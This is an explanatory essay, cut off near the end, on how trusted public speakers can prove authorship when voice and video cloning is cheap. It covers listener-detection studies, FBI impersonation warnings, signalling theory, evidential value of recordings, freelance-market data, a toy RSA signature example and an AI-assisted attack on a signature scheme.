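# How trusted speakers can prove their words are theirs when imitation is cheap

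## What did a familiar voice or face prove, and what can now be copied?

Authenticating a statement or recording means establishing who made it and that nobody has altered it since. People have mostly done this by recognising a voice, a face, handwriting or a writing style. Software can now imitate a known person's speech, appearance on video and prose, often from a small sample and for a few dollars. This matters most for speakers whose words many people act on at once, such as heads of government, central bankers, public health officials and news organisations. There are other ways to prove authorship, from digital signatures to hanging up and calling back, but each requires the public to trust something new, and some place much of that trust in a few organisations.

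### Authorship, integrity and truth

Suppose the head of a national medicines agency learns that one batch of a common blood-pressure tablet is contaminated and must tell the public not to use it. The warning goes out in a video, a post on the agency's accounts and radio interviews. In computer security, the head is called a principal, meaning a person, office or organisation to whom others can attribute statements. The agency is a separate principal, which matters if the head resigns while the warning still stands.

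A patient who sees the video needs to know whether the head of the agency made the statement (authorship) and whether the batch number is still the one the head read out (integrity). Authentication covers both. It can't show whether the tablets are contaminated; that requires separate verification of the content. If the agency's laboratory had mixed up its samples, the head might sincerely name the wrong batch. The video would then be authentic but false, and patients would throw away good tablets and keep contaminated ones.

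Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for journalists in *Holding the Line*. In their example, an investigator may establish that a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel is real and still not know whether the remnant came from an Iranian missile. A forged message can also be true, as when an impostor's warning happens to name the right batch.

People have a sensible reason to treat the two questions as one. If the agency is usually right about medicines, knowing that it made a claim is a good reason to believe the claim, which is also why an impostor would want to imitate its voice.

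### What recognition rested on

A familiar voice was never proof in the strict sense, because impressionists and forgers existed, but imitation was difficult. A good impressionist could do a limited number of voices, a forged letter took samples and practice, and a fake film of a minister needed a look-alike and a studio, or later a visual-effects team. Prose style was easier to parody than to imitate for pages on a subject the author knew well. Few people had these skills, and those who did had to spend time on each new target. A patient who heard the head of the agency on the radio could therefore assume, without thinking about it, that almost nobody else could have produced that voice. Schellmann and colleagues argue similarly that journalism never defined the "authoritative source" very exactly, and that in practice the difficulty of fabrication kept the category stable.

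Recognising a familiar voice or face was also convenient, because the speaker did nothing special and the audience needed no equipment or training. Only a forger had to make an effort. Any replacement will require extra effort from the speaker or the audience, and usually from both.

One well-documented case shows how much easier it has become to forge a voice. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a political consultant paid a magician $150 for the audio, which the magician made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that sold voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. The consultant later received a $6 million fine and two dozen criminal charges.

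### How well people tell a copy from the original

Researchers have asked listeners to decide whether the same person is speaking in two clips. In a separate task, listeners hear a single clip and decide whether the voice is a human or a machine.

Barrington and colleagues ran both tasks. They cloned the voices of 220 people using only two recorded responses from each. Clips in the collection averaged about five seconds. For the matching task, they recruited 304 listeners and did not mention that some voices might be synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs that joined a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

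Tang and Groh (2026) ran a harder test in *VIPBench*, with 1,290 listeners and interview and podcast clips of 100 American public figures. Each clone was made from a single recording, and the recordings averaged under 12 seconds. Listeners judged the clone to be the same person in 59% of their answers. They accepted two genuine recordings of one speaker only 69% of the time, so the 59% is less of an improvement on the earlier result than it looks. They wrongly matched two different people of the same gender, age bracket and accent group in 26% of answers. The listeners could therefore tell different people apart fairly well but could hardly tell a speaker from a clone, since they were about 2.7 times as likely to answer "same person" for the real speaker as for someone else, but only about 1.2 times as likely as for the clone.

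Even when people are warned that some voices are synthetic, they often mistake clones for real voices. A further 300 listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues knew that some clips were machine-made and had heard examples beforehand. They correctly labelled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 50 listeners, using clones made from about four minutes of speech. In one, listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, and showed no reliable ability to tell the two apart. In another, the figures were 70% and 72%, with sensitivity barely above zero. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every clip, so listeners had fewer cues than a telephone call might give them. The same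 listeners were much better at detecting voices that the software had invented from scratch than at detecting copies of real people.

A little practice doesn't seem to make people better at detecting synthetic speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't make their answers more accurate. The review *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes from recent studies that people can't reliably detect AI-generated voices unaided.

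Most of these listeners, however, did not know the voices. Even with Tang and Groh's public figures, about 78% of the judgments came from listeners who did not correctly name the speaker. Familiarity probably helps somewhat. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people who knew the speaker tended to find clones less trustworthy than recordings, or about equally so, while 47 strangers tended to rate the clones higher. That experiment measured how trustworthy the voices seemed, not whether listeners could detect the clones. The public's familiarity with the head of a medicines agency falls between a friend's and a stranger's, probably nearer the stranger's.

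The other qualification is that accuracy can vary with the length and spontaneity of the speech. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found median accuracy of 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that mixed the two. They suggest using open-ended questions to draw a suspicious caller into a longer conversation. This is reasonable advice for someone on the telephone, but it doesn't help a broadcast audience, who cannot question the speaker.

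The situation with video now seems much the same. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected clips of single people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and made synthetic counterparts with seven generators released in 2025 and 2026. An estimated 118 student volunteers labelled muted five-second clips over 232 sessions. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips and spotted 52.6% of the fakes. In the same sessions, they spotted 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two other collections, which consist mainly of manipulated faces rather than fully generated scenes.

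Detection rates varied widely by generator. Viewers caught about three-quarters of the clips from two of the commercial generators, but only 25.2% of those from the hardest system to detect, which needs just a single frame of real footage to animate. The same viewers wrongly called 24.0% of genuine clips fake, so 25.2% is roughly the rate expected if the clips carried no visible sign of synthesis. A forger can choose the generator, so the lowest detection rate is arguably more relevant than the average. However, viewers had limited evidence, because the clips lasted only five seconds and were muted, which kept viewers from checking whether the lips matched the words.

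Viewers did better under the conditions tested in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), correctly identifying 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones over 780 judgments. But they felt equally confident about both kinds, so viewers who were fooled could not tell from how sure they felt.

Automatic detectors cannot yet reliably tell fake clips from real ones. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. Given one fake and one real clip at random, the best detector rated the fake as more suspicious about 70% of the time, and several others were close to chance. Retraining the best detector on the output of one newer generator raised its average score, but retraining it on another's lowered it. Fakes from the generator that fooled people most were among the easier ones for software to detect, which suggests that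 people and software pick up different traces.

### Reported use against officials and candidates

Impostors have used these tools to target people in authority. On 15 May 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that since April impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials, or their contacts. The impostors used the voice to build rapport, then sent a link, supposedly for moving the conversation to another messaging platform, that gave them access to the target's personal account and the contacts stored in it.

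The FBI's December 2025 update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, dated the campaign to at least 2023 and said the senders had impersonated people including White House and Cabinet officials and members of Congress. The senders asked some targets for money transfers or copies of passports, and some for an introduction to an associate. In July 2026 the FBI described scammers who posed as FBI staff and used AI-generated videos in their promotional material.

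The FBI issued *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) on 15 October, shortly before the elections. The notice describes highly realistic voices, images and written messages that imitate candidates, campaigns and government bodies. The schemes it lists seek money and personal data through donations that never reach a campaign, merchandise that never arrives and false voter-registration pages. It warns more about fraud in a candidate's name than about false political statements, although the same imitation would work for either.

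These notices are good evidence that the practice exists but weak evidence of its scale, because those on officials and candidates do not count victims or give the share of messages that used a cloned voice. Both 2025 notices advise people to listen closely to tone and word choice, though the same sentence says a clone can sound nearly identical. Given the listening studies, the notices' better advice is to find the official's number independently and call it.

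### Four attacks on one announcement

Cloning is only one of at least four ways to use a trusted speaker's authority to harm the public, and a defence against one may not work against another.

Generative software has made it easy to copy a speaker's manner. A forger can take a few seconds of the agency head from an old interview and produce a message saying that the warning was a mistake and the tablets are safe. The forger can also keep the warning and change only the batch number, which is harder to notice because the rest of the message matches the news. Both are failures of authorship, because the head had no part in either message. Based on the figures above, a patient who relies on the sound of the voice has little chance of noticing.

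In a channel takeover, the attacker speaks through the principal's genuine account, device or key without permission. The false all-clear now appears on the agency's own page, under its own name, beside years of real announcements. It need not sound like the agency's head, since a two-line post is enough. Checking that the message came from the official account makes matters worse, because the check succeeds. Copying and takeover also make each other easier. In the campaign against US officials, impostors used an imitated voice to get into real accounts, and the December notice describes requests for authentication codes that let the impostor link a device to the victim's contact list.

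A real recording can mislead people when someone reuses it out of context. Suppose the head said three years ago, about a different product, that tests had found no danger and patients should keep taking their tablets. Someone posts that clip on the day of the new warning. If the poster has trimmed the clip, its integrity is broken, and comparing it with the original would reveal the cut. If the clip is complete, authorship and integrity are both intact, but viewers are misled about its date and subject. To resist this, a proof of authorship has to cover when the speaker said the words and what they were about.

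The remaining attack is to claim that a real statement is fake. The manufacturer of the tablets, or a commentator who distrusts the agency, declares that the authentic video is a deepfake. Schellmann and colleagues observe that dismissing something true has become very easy, and what a person gains by doing so is called the liar's dividend. Detectors can't help by finding a fake, because nothing was forged. Some patients will keep taking the contaminated tablets while the agency works out how to show that its own announcement is real.

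## Why do some signals stay trustworthy when copying is cheap?

The head of the medicines agency can deny a false all-clear, but an impostor can also deny the real warning. Both denials take almost no effort to make, so a patient who has only the denials to go on has no reason to believe one over the other.

Signalling theory, which economists and biologists have worked on for about fifty years, describes when receivers can rely on a signal even though some senders would gain by faking it. A signal is anything a sender does that a receiver can observe and use to infer something hidden, such as a worker's ability, a bird's strength or a speaker's identity.

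### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, so that it matters only through what the receiver does next. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, such as how dangerous a batch of tablets is. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver, knowing that lying carries no direct penalty, then chooses an action that affects them both.

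Such talk can still inform the receiver, but usually only roughly. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. The more alike the two sides' interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

In a simple version of the model, danger runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Patients want to take precautions that match the danger, and the agency would like them to be 0.1 more cautious than that. If patients believed exact figures, the agency would add 0.1 to each one, and patients would learn to discount them. The most the agency can credibly communicate is whether the danger is below or above 0.3. Patients who hear "below" choose precautions of 0.15, the middle of that range, and patients who hear "above" choose 0.65. When the danger is exactly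 0.3, the agency would like precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the agency wanted only 0.05 more caution than patients did, it could credibly use three grades of danger. If it wanted 0.25 more, it could not credibly tell patients anything about the danger.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a sender can reveal everything when their interests coincide with the receiver's, but when those interests are exactly opposed, only "babbling" remains, which the receiver does best to ignore. An impostor and a patient have nearly opposed interests, because the impostor wants to be believed and the patient wants to believe only the real head of the agency. So the sentence "I am the head of the agency" can't identify anyone, since every impostor would use it if patients believed it.

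Other economists have studied the opposite case, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum. A familiar voice used to be near the end where lying is impossible, but cloning has moved it much closer to cheap talk.

### Costs that separate the able from the rest

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is about how employers can learn about applicants' abilities without taking their word for it. Spence distinguished indices, visible features such as age that a person can't alter, from signals, such as education, that a person can alter by spending money, time or effort. By this definition, a listener forty years ago could treat a speaker's voice almost as an index, but cloning has turned it into a signal.

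Spence's main example has two groups of workers. Less able workers produce 1 for an employer and more able workers produce 2. Education doesn't change what either group produces. A level *y* of education costs a less able worker *y* and a more able worker *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. Employers can't see ability, so they pay 2 to anyone who has reached some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Stopping short of *y\** or going beyond it brings no extra pay, so each worker chooses between no education and exactly *y\**.

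Any worker gets 1 without education. With it, a less able worker gets 2 − *y\** and a more able one gets 2 − *y\**/2. The less able therefore skip education if *y\** is more than 1, and the more able study if *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers correctly. If *y\** is 1.5, for example, a less able worker would get 0.5 by studying, while a more able one gets 1.25. Employers then find that the educated workers they hire produce 2, which confirms the belief they started with. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because the two groups send different signals.

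Suppose a new teaching method halves the cost of education for the less able, so that it costs everyone *y*/2. With the requirement still at 1.5, everyone can net 1.25 by studying, and everyone does. Employers find that educated workers are no better than average and stop paying extra for education. Education still costs the more able as much as before, but it no longer identifies them because it costs everyone else the same. Spence called it a critical assumption that signalling costs be lower for more productive people.

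The example also shows that making a signal more demanding than necessary has no benefit. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 leaves more able people worse off and gives employers no new information.

### Whether honesty has to be expensive

Biologists face a similar puzzle in animals. A peacock's tail seems to show peahens that its owner is healthy, but it isn't obvious why unhealthy males don't grow equally impressive ones. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that such displays are reliable because they are a burden, since only a strong male could survive with such a tail. This idea became known as the handicap principle, and Zahavi later summarized it as "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

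*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how this idea became the leading explanation of honest signals. Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of males advertising their quality to females. In the model, any increase in display reduces a low-quality male's survival and reproduction more than a high-quality male's. Grafen concluded that this vindicated Zahavi, and most of the field agreed.

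Penn and Számadó argue that the model supports a different idea, because its males do not gain by wasting resources. Each male invests in display until more would harm him more than it helped, and a weak male reaches that point sooner. Display is a burden to strong males too, but the burden is not what makes their displays honest. This reasoning is much closer to Spence's than to Zahavi's.

In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) derived the full set of cost functions that keep signals honest in a broad class of games between one signaller and one receiver. They found that the cost honest signallers incur doesn't affect whether honesty is stable. That cost can be zero or even negative, in which case the signaller benefits from sending the signal whatever the receiver does. Honesty depends instead on the trade-off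 involved in exaggerating, that is, how the extra cost of exaggerating compares with what the signaller would gain from it.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) provides some experimental support. In the experiment, 196 students in Budapest played a signalling game. A computer assigned each signaller high or low quality, which the receiver could not see. The signaller chose a weak or a strong signal, and the receiver decided whether to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints. Every signaller wanted the prize, but receivers did well only if they gave it to high-quality signallers and refused it to the others.

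In the condition where theory predicted honesty, the strong signal cost low-quality signallers 1,500 forints more than the weak one, which was more than the prize was worth, but cost high-quality signallers only 200 more. In the other conditions, the extra cost was the same for both types, either nothing or 1,500 forints. The experimenters also varied whether the strong signal left high-quality signallers 100 forints poorer, no better or worse off, or 100 forints richer. Whether the extra cost differed between the two types affected honesty far more than the price honest signallers paid. When it did differ, honesty was very high even if the strong signal left honest signallers better off. However, the experimenters fixed all these costs, whereas a real forger's costs can fall quickly and audiences have to guess them.

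The head of the agency therefore doesn't need an expensive ceremony to prove sincerity, and a lavish studio would help only if an impostor found it harder to imitate than a plain one. The head's voice used to work well, even though using it took no special effort. A digital signature, which a computer calculates almost instantly from a message and a secret key, could work the same way, as long as an impostor can't get the key.

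### Penalties after discovery

A deceiver may also suffer later. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, distinguishes the effort or resources needed to produce a dishonest signal from the harm its sender suffers when others discover it. House sparrows have patches of plumage that indicate dominance, which lets them settle disputes without fighting. When a sparrow's patch turns out to be misleading, other birds may harass it, fight it or exclude it. Vervet monkeys and ground squirrels ignore individuals that often give unreliable signals. People both retaliate against liars and stop believing them. They also gossip, so a lie can damage someone's standing with people who never heard it.

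Spence saw that reputation could keep signals accurate in place of signalling costs. Job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accurate signals, but more prominent participants can. The head of a medicines agency is prominent enough to build one. A head who lied about one batch would find it harder to persuade patients about the next, so patients have some reason to believe a warning that really comes from the head.

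A trusted speaker's reputation gives the public no reason to believe an impostor. Someone who imitates the speaker's voice also benefits from that reputation, and if the public discovers the lie before the imitation, the speaker takes the blame. Reputation can keep speakers honest only if the public can tell who said what, so losing authentication also weakens one of the main reasons to trust what the real speakers say.

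People can also spread a falsehood while avoiding responsibility for it. Marsili discusses reposting, which often leaves unclear whether the person agrees with the original message. When an interviewer challenged Donald Trump about sharing invented crime statistics, he replied, "All it was is a retweet." A user who reposts a fake all-clear can make a similar excuse, and will probably lose less standing than someone who made the claim directly.

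Legal penalties can reach some impostors whom gossip can't. The consultant behind the fake Biden call was fined 40,000 times what the audio cost. Such a fine is a strong deterrent to someone who lives in the United States and expects to be caught, but a weak one to an anonymous group abroad.

### The honest-signal condition

One inequality can combine production costs and later penalties. It is a simplification based loosely on Spence's model, and neither Spence nor the biologists derived it.

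Let *G* be what being believed is worth to an impostor. The impostor can choose among several attack routes, such as copying a voice, taking over an account or bribing an employee. Route *j* costs *c<sub>j</sub>* to carry out and brings a chance *p<sub>j</sub>* of a penalty *L<sub>j</sub>*. The expected profit from that route is

*G* − *c<sub>j</sub>* − *p<sub>j</sub>L<sub>j</sub>*.

The impostor will choose the most profitable route, which is the one where *c<sub>j</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>L<sub>j</sub>* is smallest. The signal therefore stays trustworthy only if even that route loses money:

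min<sub>*j*</sub> (*c<sub>j</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>L<sub>j</sub>*) > *G*.

In Spence's example, a less able worker gains 1 by passing as more able. The only way to do so is to acquire education at a cost of *y\**, and there is no penalty for passing. The honest-signal condition therefore becomes *y\** > 1, the first of Spence's two inequalities. The second, *y\** < 2, ensures that education is still worthwhile for workers who really are more able. A method of authentication must likewise be worthwhile for genuine speakers, or they won't use it.

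Suppose being believed is worth $100 to an impostor, leaving aside for now penalties and other ways to be believed. If copying a speaker's voice costs $500, the impostor loses $400 by doing it. If the cost falls to $1, the impostor gains $99. Hearing the voice is then no longer a good reason to believe that the speaker is present, even though the speaker's own voice hasn't changed.

Penalties alone could fix this, but they would have to be large. Since copying costs 1, the expected penalty must exceed 99. The actual penalty must then exceed 990 if the authorities catch one impostor in ten, and 9,900 if they catch one in a hundred.

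The speaker could instead adopt a signal that is harder to copy. Suppose the medicines agency starts signing its announcements digitally, and patients ignore anything unsigned. An impostor might then have the following options (the numbers are invented).

| Attack route | Cost | Chance of penalty | Penalty | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a signature without the key | 1,000,000 | 0% | – | 1,000,000 |
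| Bribe an employee who can sign | 90 | 25% | 400 | 190 |
| Steal an employee's login | 40 | 5% | 400 | 60 |

With *G* at 100, stealing a login still yields a profit of 40, so the condition fails. Making the signature a thousand times harder to forge would not help, because a sensible impostor would steal a login instead. Requiring a second employee to approve each announcement would be more useful. If that raised the cost of stealing access from 40 to 140, the cheapest route would cost 160 in total and the condition would hold. It would fail again if *G* rose above 160, which could happen as more people came to rely on the agency.

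The example also depends heavily on patients ignoring unsigned messages. If many of them would still act on an unsigned video, an impostor can clone the head's voice for 1 and skip the signature. The prize would be smaller, since some patients would check, but it would only have to exceed 1.

The inequality assumes that every attack succeeds. If an attack works only some of the time, the impostor's expected gain is *G* multiplied by the chance of success, and the costs need to exceed only that smaller amount. But a low success rate gives little protection when attempts are very cheap. At a cost of 1 and with no penalty, a cloned message aimed at a prize of 100 pays off if it works more than once in a hundred tries. The inequality also assumes that impostors weigh costs against gains and correctly judge their chances of being caught. Some attackers are reckless, and some have a government's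 budget and care little about money. The condition is therefore more useful for finding a system's weakest point than for predicting the number of attacks.

### How much a recording proves

Patients also have to decide how much to believe a recording when some fakes get through. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The philosopher Don Fallis has used this kind of reasoning to explain what is wrong with fake video that is easy to make.

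In *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis describes video as often the next best thing to seeing an event in person. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports the core of the argument, which is that people trust recordings partly because faking them has been slow and expensive, so videos carry less information when fakes become cheap and easy to make. Fallis relies on fellow philosopher Brian Skyrms' account, in which a signal carries information about an event by changing how probable the event is.

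If 1% of 10,000 rumours that a politician accepted a bribe are true, and a clip of the event exists for 90% of the true ones, there are 90 genuine clips. When convincing fakes are rare, perhaps one false rumour in a thousand has a clip, which adds about 10 fakes. A viewer who sees a clip can then be about 90% confident that the bribe took place. If fakes become so common that 30% of false rumours have a clip, there are 2,970 fakes and still only 90 genuine clips, so the viewer should be only about 3% confident.

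The likelihood ratio has fallen from 900 (0.9 divided by 0.001) to 3 (0.9 divided by 0.3). On Skyrms's measure, which takes the logarithm of the change in probability, the clip now carries about 1.6 bits of information about the bribe instead of 6.5. The genuine clips are as accurate as before, but they have lost most of their value as evidence because viewers can't tell them from the fakes.

The loss is greatest for surprising claims. If a rumour already had an even chance of being true, the same change would lower a viewer's confidence from 99.9% to 75%, still high enough to take it seriously. Recordings used to be most useful for showing things that people would otherwise have refused to believe.

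How worried we should be depends on how common convincing fakes are, and 30% is a deliberately extreme figure. If the share of false rumours with a clip rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%, confidence would fall from 90% to 82%. At 1% it would be 48%. Atencia-Linares (2022) uses a theory of animal signals to make a similar reply to Fallis in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, arguing that deepfakes may well increase the number of false positives but that the resulting threat to knowledge could still be negligible.

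Another objection is that viewers don't judge clips by appearance alone. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that the believability of visual misinformation doesn't necessarily depend on technical quality. For instance, a viewer might reject a flawless clip from an unknown account but accept a crude one that fits what they already think.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, questions whether the difficulty of faking was ever the main reason to trust recordings. Digital editing made photographs easy to alter long before deepfakes, yet people kept learning from photographs. To explain this, Habgood-Coote draws on the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who says that among people who use photography to inform, manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished". Viewers rely on a practice of making, editing and publishing recordings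 whose members enforce its norms. Some people already break those norms by cutting clips misleadingly, slowing them down or presenting them out of context. On this view, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat worse but do not destroy it.

In terms of the honest-signal condition, Lopes's explanation amounts to saying that *c* fell years ago but *pL* stayed high. That is plausible for a news photographer, who has a reputation and a career to lose, but much less plausible for an anonymous account, whose owner can publish a fake and disappear. Habgood-Coote's argument therefore gives viewers a reason to keep trusting recordings from identifiable, accountable sources, but they still need to know whether a recording really came from such a source.

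This is consistent with Fallis's argument, because what matters is how likely a clip like this one would be to appear *from this source* if the event hadn't happened. Fakes might be common on social media but very rare on the agency's own website. If a viewer can reliably tell the two sources apart, a clip on the website can still justify 90% confidence while an identical clip elsewhere justifies 3%.

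### Job applications before and after language models

Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short remote jobs, is a good place to study what happens when a signal suddenly becomes easy to produce. Its records include what applicants wrote, how long they took and whether they got the job. Employers there are trying to judge ability, not identity, so the evidence applies to voices only by analogy. But the mechanism is the same, because employers had learned to rely on something that weak applicants found hard to produce, and software then produced it for everyone.

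In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score the proposals, giving most weight to whether the applicant had engaged with the details of the job. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same applicant received no points for tailoring. They also estimated effort from the time between an applicant's first click on a job post and the application.

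Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employers valued well-tailored proposals. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved an applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering their price by about $26, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250. Applicants who had spent longer on their proposals were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating.

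The average application took about a minute and a half. Even that small effort could be informative because careless applicants spent less on each job, which fits the biologists' argument that an honest signal need not be burdensome to send. But because the effort was so small, software could undermine the signal by saving applicants very little time.

In applications from late March 2024 on, the same difference in score was worth about $15, and scores no longer predicted whether the applicant would complete the job with five stars. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that applicants spent more time on tended to score lower. The proposals' scores varied more than before, so they had not all become alike. Employers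 could still see which proposals were better tailored, but tailoring had become a poor guide to who would do good work.

Besides taking these measurements, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT and used it to simulate hiring if written proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired applicants in the most able fifth 19% less often and those in the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able applicants tended to have higher costs, so they found it hard to compete on price once they could no longer show that they were better. The simulation describes an extreme case, since employers on the website still gave some weight to proposals in 2024. Nobody can observe ability directly, so the figures also depend on the model's estimates of it.

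*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) looks more closely at the introduction of the website's writing tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The researchers measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a cover letter matched those in the job post. Only applicants with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so they could compare how letters changed for people with and without access. They found that using the tool made letters much better tailored, and that people who had previously written generic letters improved the most.

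After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that employers start with applicants) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site in the previous three months reacted more strongly than those who had not, perhaps because they were more familiar with what applications used to look like.

The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for letters written without the website's tool, falling by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of these applicants may have used ChatGPT instead, but the theory predicts this pattern when receivers can't tell careful work from an easily made imitation. Fallis argues that genuine recordings lose credibility in the same way.

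Employers turned to evidence that was harder to fake. The link between callbacks and an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews on the site, grew 22% stronger, although the score's link with final offers did not clearly change. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled or completed during the months they studied. The simulation's results were more pessimistic, but the two are compatible because employers could fill as many jobs at the same wages while choosing less able people. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

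Cui and colleagues also caution that their data cover a short period and an unusual market, in which employers can easily look up an applicant's history. Graduates looking for a first job and students applying to university have much less of a record. Even on Freelancer.com, the shift towards work histories may favour established workers over newcomers, however good the newcomers are.

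## What does a digital signature prove, and what else must be trusted?

Software can't learn to forge a digital signature by studying thousands of genuine ones, as it could with cover letters on Freelancer.com. The signer computes the signature from a message and a secret number, and anyone can check it with a matching public number. If the check succeeds, whoever signed that exact message almost certainly had access to the secret number. The check doesn't show whether that number belongs to the head of the medicines agency. Establishing that requires trusting people, devices and records.

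### A signature in small numbers

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA, the first practical method, in the late 1970s, and it is still widely used. With small enough numbers, a person can do every step on a pocket calculator.

To generate its keys, the agency picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. It then subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. Finally, it chooses two exponents, 3 and 7, whose product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The agency publishes 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps 7, its private key, secret.

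Messages can be long, so the agency reduces each one to a short number called a hash. In this toy version, the hash of a recall notice is the remainder after dividing the batch number by 33. Batch 4162 has a hash of 4, because 4162 = 126 × 33 + 4.

To sign the notice, the agency raises the hash, 4, to the power of the agency's secret exponent, 7, and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, the signature is 16.

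A pharmacist who receives the notice raises the signature to the public exponent, which gives 16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4 (4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4), which matches the hash of the notice, so the signature is valid. If a forger had changed the batch number to 4163, the hash would be 5 and the check would fail.

The toy key is insecure because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret exponent. Real RSA keys usually have 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of that size. The toy hash is insecure too, because batch 4195 also has a hash of 4, so a forger could move the signature to that notice. Real hash functions typically produce 256 bits, and their designers aim to make it infeasible to find two messages with the same hash.

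A less obvious weakness appears once the agency has signed two notices. Batch 4160 has a hash of 2, and its signature is 29. A forger who multiplies the two genuine signatures gets 16 × 29 = 464, which leaves a remainder of 2. Since 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, 2 is a valid signature for any notice with a hash of 8, such as one recalling batch 4166. The forger can therefore sign that notice without knowing the secret exponent. Real RSA systems prevent this by using a proper hash and a fixed message format, so that multiplying genuine signatures doesn't produce a signature a forger could use.

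In 1988 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Rivest set out the security goal that cryptographers now treat as standard. An attacker who can get signatures on any messages they like, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures, must still be unable to sign any new message, even a meaningless one. The toy fails this test after two signatures. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that, for many real methods, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. How hard that problem is remains an open question.

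Voice cloning works by learning from samples, but a signature scheme that meets this security goal resists forgery even when the attacker has as many sample signatures as they can request. A forger with a flawless clone of the head's voice can make a convincing audio file but still can't sign it. In terms of the honest-signal condition, copying a voice has become much easier, while forging a signature is as hard as before. Cloning can still help a forger deceive the people who control the key, for example by phoning the press office in the head's voice and asking for something to be signed urgently.

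### Attacks on the mathematics

Forging a signature can also become easier if someone finds a better way to solve the underlying mathematical problem. In 2026, AI systems began to find such improvements.

HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for new signature methods that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could factor big numbers quickly and so break RSA. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers set its Claude Mythos Preview model to work on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

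HAWK's security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but had not shown whether anyone could do so. Two copies of the model explored the idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other made it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

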